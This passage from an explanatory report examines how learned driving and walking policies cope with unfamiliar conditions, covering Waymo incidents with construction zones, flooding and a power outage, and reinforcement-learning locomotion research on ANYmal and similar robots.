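| Planned freeway closures in Phoenix, April 2026 | Drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in six events | The cars did not recognise the signs |
| Freeway lane closures in the San Francisco Bay Area, May 2026 | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both |
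| Flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, April 2026 | One empty car detected the water, slowed down and continued | None |
| Traffic lights without power in San Francisco, December 2025 | Some cars held up traffic while they waited for a response | A backlog of requests for confirmation |

Fixing the two causes in the Bay Area requires better perception, so that cars recognise closed lanes, and different priorities, so that avoiding something else does not lead them into a lane they have recognised as closed. Waymo's wording does not make clear how many cars had each problem, but its software update addressed both. The new version also slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

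The seven failures in one day are not independent results, because the cars ran closely related software and met similar cones. Whatever misled one car was likely to mislead the next. For the same reason, the construction recall covered all 3,871 vehicles whose software could drive on freeways without a person, whether or not they had failed.

The flooded road is a clearer case of a wrong response, since the car had detected water that it might not be able to cross. But the filing gives no cause, so blaming the reward used in training, the training data or a hand-written rule would be a guess. Waymo first changed its maps and weather limits to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood, and was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May 2026.

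Keeping cars away from flood-prone roads is sensible, but it can improve an operator's later record even if the driving policy hasn't changed. In the same way, an agent's score would rise if researchers removed every maze it had failed from their test set.

The power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The explanation for the stoppages is less obvious than an inability to handle junctions without working lights. According to Waymo, the cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

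The problem arose because Waymo's cars sometimes send a request for confirmation before crossing. The company had introduced these checks when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many cars sent requests at once that the responses came late. Waymo paused the service and later began giving its cars information about regional outages. If Waymo's account is right, the driving software mostly handled the change in the junction's rules but the support system could not keep up with the requests, which the number of stopped cars alone would not have shown.

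### Legged robots outdoors

Walking robots are a clearer test of reinforcement learning. Researchers can train a walking policy almost entirely in simulation and then use it to control a real robot without further training. They also know which terrains they generated for training, so they can tell whether the ground outdoors differs from those.

In 2020, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. The simulated terrain consisted of rigid hills, steps and stairs. The robot had no camera input and relied on measurements from its own joints and body. It still walked through mud, snow, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water, none of which were in the simulation.

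A robot that senses terrain only by touch has to hit an obstacle before it can respond, which makes it slow on stairs and unsafe near a drop. In 2022, Miki, Lee and colleagues also gave their robot information about the shape of the ground ahead. That information is often wrong outdoors, where tall grass can look solid and snow can hide a hole. Their policy therefore learned to combine it with what the robot sensed through its legs, and to rely more on touch when the two conflicted. On a hiking trail near Zurich, the robot climbed 120 metres in 31 minutes without a fall, four minutes faster than the estimate for a human hiker.

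The hike is impressive, but it followed a single route that people chose, and we can't estimate a failure rate from it. Results are less impressive in simulations with held-out terrain, where two of Gilewicz and colleagues' robots had success rates under 50%. Those robots couldn't see the terrain, so we can infer little about the best current systems from their results. Still, outdoor demonstrations usually show robots on ground they can handle.

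Newer work widens the range of terrain and automates the choice of what to practise. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies terrain type, difficulty, and the robot's target speed and turning rate together. This suits cases where designers don't know in advance which combinations will be hard. The researchers ran the trained policy on a real ANYmal.

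*ViSiR-Parkour* (2026), from November, trains a four-legged robot to cross obstacle courses using vision. The training has two stages.

1. A "teacher" policy learns by PPO in simulation. It receives privileged observations, meaning information that a real robot would not have. A curriculum moves the simulated robots between terrains according to their progress, and some terrains combine several basic types.
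2. A "student" policy learns to do the same job from visual input. It partly imitates the teacher, which supplies the correct action in situations that the student gets itself into, and partly learns from reward by PPO.

The student learns from situations it gets into itself, so it practises recovering from mistakes, which the models trained on shortest taxi routes did not. On the real robot, another network turns images from two cameras into a clean depth image, so the student's input is closer to what it had in simulation.

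In simulation, the robot crossed terrain shapes and layouts that the researchers had excluded from training, which is a direct test of structural shift. It then crossed real indoor courses and difficult outdoor ground. The outdoor runs show that the skill transfers to a physical robot, but they don't isolate the effect of a new layout, because the images, surfaces and motors were also new.

### Footing and route-finding

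Many robots use separate systems to place their feet and to choose a route. In 2024 another ETH Zurich team, led by Joonho Lee, tested a robot with wheels on the ends of its legs in Zurich and Seville. One policy trained by reinforcement learning controlled the legs and wheels, and a second steered around nearby obstacles. The robot completed journeys of more than a kilometre, but a conventional planner chose the route from a map, so the learned policies did not have to work out how the streets connected.

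The division is less clear off the road. Xu, Pan and Xiao, also in 2024, trained a small four-wheeled robot to drive over piles of rock. Their method, Verti-Selector, retrains the robot on terrain where its predictions of future reward were most wrong, much as prioritised level replay returns to mazes with high estimated regret. They reported a 23% improvement in success rate, and tested the robot on physical rocks as well as in simulation. The robot has to choose its path carefully because it can't step over boulders, but crossing a rock pile requires planning over a much shorter distance than finding a route across open country.

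Footing probably transfers better because it depends mostly on what is close by. A new hillside consists largely of slopes, steps and holes like those in the simulator, and their arrangement has little effect on the robot's next step. Arrangement matters much more in a maze, where one wall at the far end can change which way the agent should turn at the start.

Training can also cover terrain more easily than layouts, because step heights and slopes vary along a scale and layouts usually don't. A robot that has practised on steps of 10 and 20 centimetres will probably cope with one of 15. Gravity also works the same way on every hillside, whereas a habit such as keeping right may work in one maze and fail in another.

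Some mistakes also take longer to detect than others. A robot can detect a slip at once and move another leg to catch itself, but if it enters the wrong valley, it may walk for twenty minutes before it reaches a cliff, and by then it has to remember where it turned. Random pushes and uneven ground in simulation give it thousands of chances to practise recovering from a slip, but a long detour uses up most of an episode, so it gets less practice at recovering from wrong turns.

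This explanation fits the evidence, but the outdoor tests don't establish it because they rarely measure both walking and route-finding in the same robot. Researchers could test one robot on a marked path over unfamiliar ground, then on flat ground where it has to find its own way through an unfamiliar arrangement of walls. Counting falls and wrong turns separately would show which skill had failed to transfer.
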